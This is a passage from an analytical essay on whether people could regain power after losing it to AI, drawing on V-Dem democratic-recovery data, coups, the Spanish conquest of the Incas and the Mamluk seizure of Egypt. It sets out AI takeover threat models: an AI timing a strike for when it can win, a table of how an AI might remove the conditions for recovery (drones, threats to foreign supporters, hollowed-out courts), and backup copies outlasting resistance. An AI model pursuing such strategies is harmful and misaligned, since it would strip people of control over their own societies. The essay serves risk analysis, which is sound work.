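The Spanish conquests are stronger evidence about allies. The Cañari and Chachapoya peoples fought for the Spanish at Cuzco in 1536 and again at Vilcabamba in 1572, and the viceroy exempted them from taxes as a reward. Cortés's allies fared worse, because the Spanish broke their treaties with them and came to rule them too. Helping a powerful stranger can be a reasonable gamble for a group that hates its current rulers. But the Spanish kept needing their allies for decades, and an AI with enough robots might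 not need human allies for that long.

### How often democracies recover

At first sight, gradual losses of power have a better record of recovery. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores how democratic each country is on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a substantial decline *autocratisation*. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a *democratic turnaround* as an episode in which a recovery closely follows such a decline and is directly connected to it. The country returns to roughly its earlier score in a *U-turn* and ends up with a higher one in a *J-turn*.

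Nord (2025) counts 198 episodes of autocratisation between 1900 and 2023, of which 102, or 52%, turned around. She calls all 102 U-turns, though the total probably includes J-turns. V-Dem reports that when the decline began in a democracy, 46% of episodes led to a breakdown of democracy followed by a recovery. Capacity4dev's *U-turns* reports that only 11% stopped before democracy broke down, and that most recoveries came within five years of the start of the decline.

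That timing could mean that people have to act before a new ruler has settled in. It could also mean that weak autocrats fall quickly and strong ones last, in which case acting sooner against a strong one would not have helped. The timing alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

A recovery may also restore little power. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended with a score below 0.5, too low to count as a democracy. People in those countries regained only the limited influence they had before.

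Bianchi and colleagues then checked whether countries that returned to democracy stayed at that level for at least five years. Before 1994, 81.8% did. After that, only 10.5% did. These were Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The percentages don't quite match the published counts, which list 21 later cases, five of them too recent to judge, but two out of 16 would still be only 12.5%.

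The test is strict because a country fails if its score falls by more than 0.05 within five years. A country that recovered to 0.80 and then slipped to 0.74 would fail while still scoring well above the threshold for a democracy. The low figure is therefore stronger evidence that recent recoveries have been unstable than that nearly all of them ended in dictatorship.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy’s Surprising Resilience*, argue that most countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 have stayed that way, partly because would-be autocrats struggle to consolidate power. Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find that autocracies look more durable than democracies mainly because of the mix of countries and periods in the data.

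### Why winning back office may not be enough

Bianchi and colleagues blame the short recoveries partly on what the previous government leaves behind. After winning power in Poland in 2015, the Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court and the public broadcasters with its supporters. It lost its majority in 2023, but the court and a president allied with the party then obstructed the new government's reforms. The new government could follow the rules and make slow progress, or break them and weaken the respect for law that it was trying to restore. In 2025, another candidate backed by the party won the presidency.

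Opposition leaders who win office may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, became president of Zambia in 2021 after promising to restore democracy. His government made some reforms, then kept opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Meanwhile, foreign governments have cut their support for democracy abroad, and many voters have become more tolerant of strong rulers.

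People who regained control from an AI could face worse versions of the same problems. They might win an election and find that AI systems still ran the ministries and that no person knew how to run them. The surveillance network that had protected the AI would be just as useful to the new government, which might find reasons to keep it. A recovery would then last only if people had already planned how to replace the systems and who would have to give up which powers.

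### Servants who became rulers

Dependence can grow slowly and end in a sudden seizure of power. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, many of them Turkic, and trained them as elite soldiers called Mamluks. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous essay that compares the Mamluks to AI systems, describes the rulers' precautions. Training took 10 to 15 years and included conversion to Islam, after which the sultan freed the soldiers and gave them rights to land. The land returned to the state when they died, and their children could not become Mamluks, so no family could build up power over generations.

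In the thirteenth century, the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who feared his own relatives, bought about a thousand of these boys. They became his best troops. They were decisive in defeating the French crusade that landed in Egypt in 1249, and they captured the French king. Al-Salih died during the war, and his son Turanshah threatened to purge the senior Mamluks. They killed him in May 1250 and ran the country themselves, first with al-Salih's widow on the throne and later with a ten-year-old boy from the old dynasty.

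The precautions were a sensible way to stop one soldier from founding a dynasty, but they did nothing to stop a thousand soldiers from acting together. Developers who test AI models one at a time could make the same mistake. By the end of the century, the Mamluks also controlled the buying and training of new Mamluks, so no outsider could raise a replacement force loyal to someone else.

Blaydes, who studies property rights under the Mamluks, dates their rule from 1250 to 1517, when the Ottoman Empire conquered Egypt. Al-Salih's family never regained power. The 47 sultans of that period ruled for an average of 5.7 years each, so people who only wanted to remove a particular ruler often succeeded, but it took a foreign army to remove the Mamluks as a group.

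The essay also describes Mamluk Cairo as one of the largest and richest cities of its time, and quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought God had sent the Mamluks to save Islam. The Mamluks' subjects could prosper without being able to remove their rulers. But the Mamluks shared their subjects' religion and ate the food they grew, and an AI might have no such reason to treat people well. The Mamluks also relied on a steady supply of boys from abroad, which nobody thought to cut off. An AI that couldn't yet make its own computer chips could depend on an outside supply in the same way.

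### Why these rates are not the odds for AI

None of these cases resembles AI closely enough to justify choosing either the 52% from V-Dem or the 10.5% from Bianchi and colleagues as a single estimate. The records are also incomplete in ways that bias them.

People who plan a coup usually wait until they think they can win. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because governments often invent them, so plotters who gave up don't appear in the data. The success rate of about half in their data therefore applies to plotters who thought the moment was right, and would be too high for plotters who struck at a random time. An AI that could estimate its own chances well might wait longer and win more often.

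Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* describes research on eight countries that recently halted or reversed a decline in democracy, including South Korea, Slovenia and Zambia. The countries seemed to share limits on the leader's power, mass protest, a change of government, a united opposition and foreign support. But because the research looks only at successes, without comparing them with countries that failed to recover, we can't tell how much these conditions helped. Zambia's later troubles also show that a country can have them and still slip back.

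Historical datasets may omit the worst losses of power. V-Dem's figures, for example, begin in 1900, more than three centuries after the Inca state disappeared. No record could include the permanent disempowerment or extinction of all humanity, because there would be no free historians left to compile it.

Even a complete record would contain almost no rulers who could do without people. To see why this matters, suppose people regain power 70% of the time from rulers who need them and 5% of the time from rulers who don't. If 95% of past rulers needed people, the overall rate of recovery would be

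$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.67.$$

People's chance of regaining power from a self-sufficient AI can't be estimated from history, because every past ruler has depended on human labour. Hypothetically, people could have regained lost power in two out of three past cases and still have only a one in 20 chance against such an AI.

### Which conditions for recovery could an AI remove?

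History is more useful for showing what recoveries depend on. A few conditions recur in cases that otherwise have little in common.

| Condition | Where it mattered | How an AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces that could refuse to join in | Senegal in 1962 | Use machines that it controls directly |
| Safe territory | Vilcabamba, most insurgencies | Watch remote areas with drones and sensors |
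| Outside support | Insurgencies, recent democratic recoveries | Threaten the supporters or offer them separate deals |
| Courts and elections that still had power | Recent democratic recoveries | Leave them in place but make the real decisions elsewhere |
| Rulers who made mistakes | Democracies that stopped short of breakdown | Make fewer mistakes, or correct them sooner |

The last condition comes from a V-Dem finding, reported by Capacity4dev, that when a democracy survives an attack from its own leader, the leader has typically made a serious error, such as mismanaging the economy. An AI would probably run an economy better than most autocrats do, but it might make mistakes that no human ruler would.

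Outside support is the condition for regaining power that is most likely to survive partial disempowerment. If an AI controlled one country, other countries could give the people there money, weapons and somewhere to retreat to. The Spanish had outside support in their war against the Incas, who had none. An AI with data centres and factories in several countries would also have outside support, since each site could resupply the others. Governments that wanted to help people resisting it would therefore have to cut off that support too.

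Human rulers grow old and die, which creates openings for resistance, as al-Salih's death did for the Mamluks. But deaths can also weaken the resistance. The Incas in Vilcabamba had to restart negotiations each time a ruler died, and they lost everything within about a year of Titu Cusi's death. The Spanish also lost leader after leader, but their colonial institutions could appoint new ones and send another army. An AI with backup copies could be harder to outlast than any of those institutions, while the people resisting it would still have to train successors.
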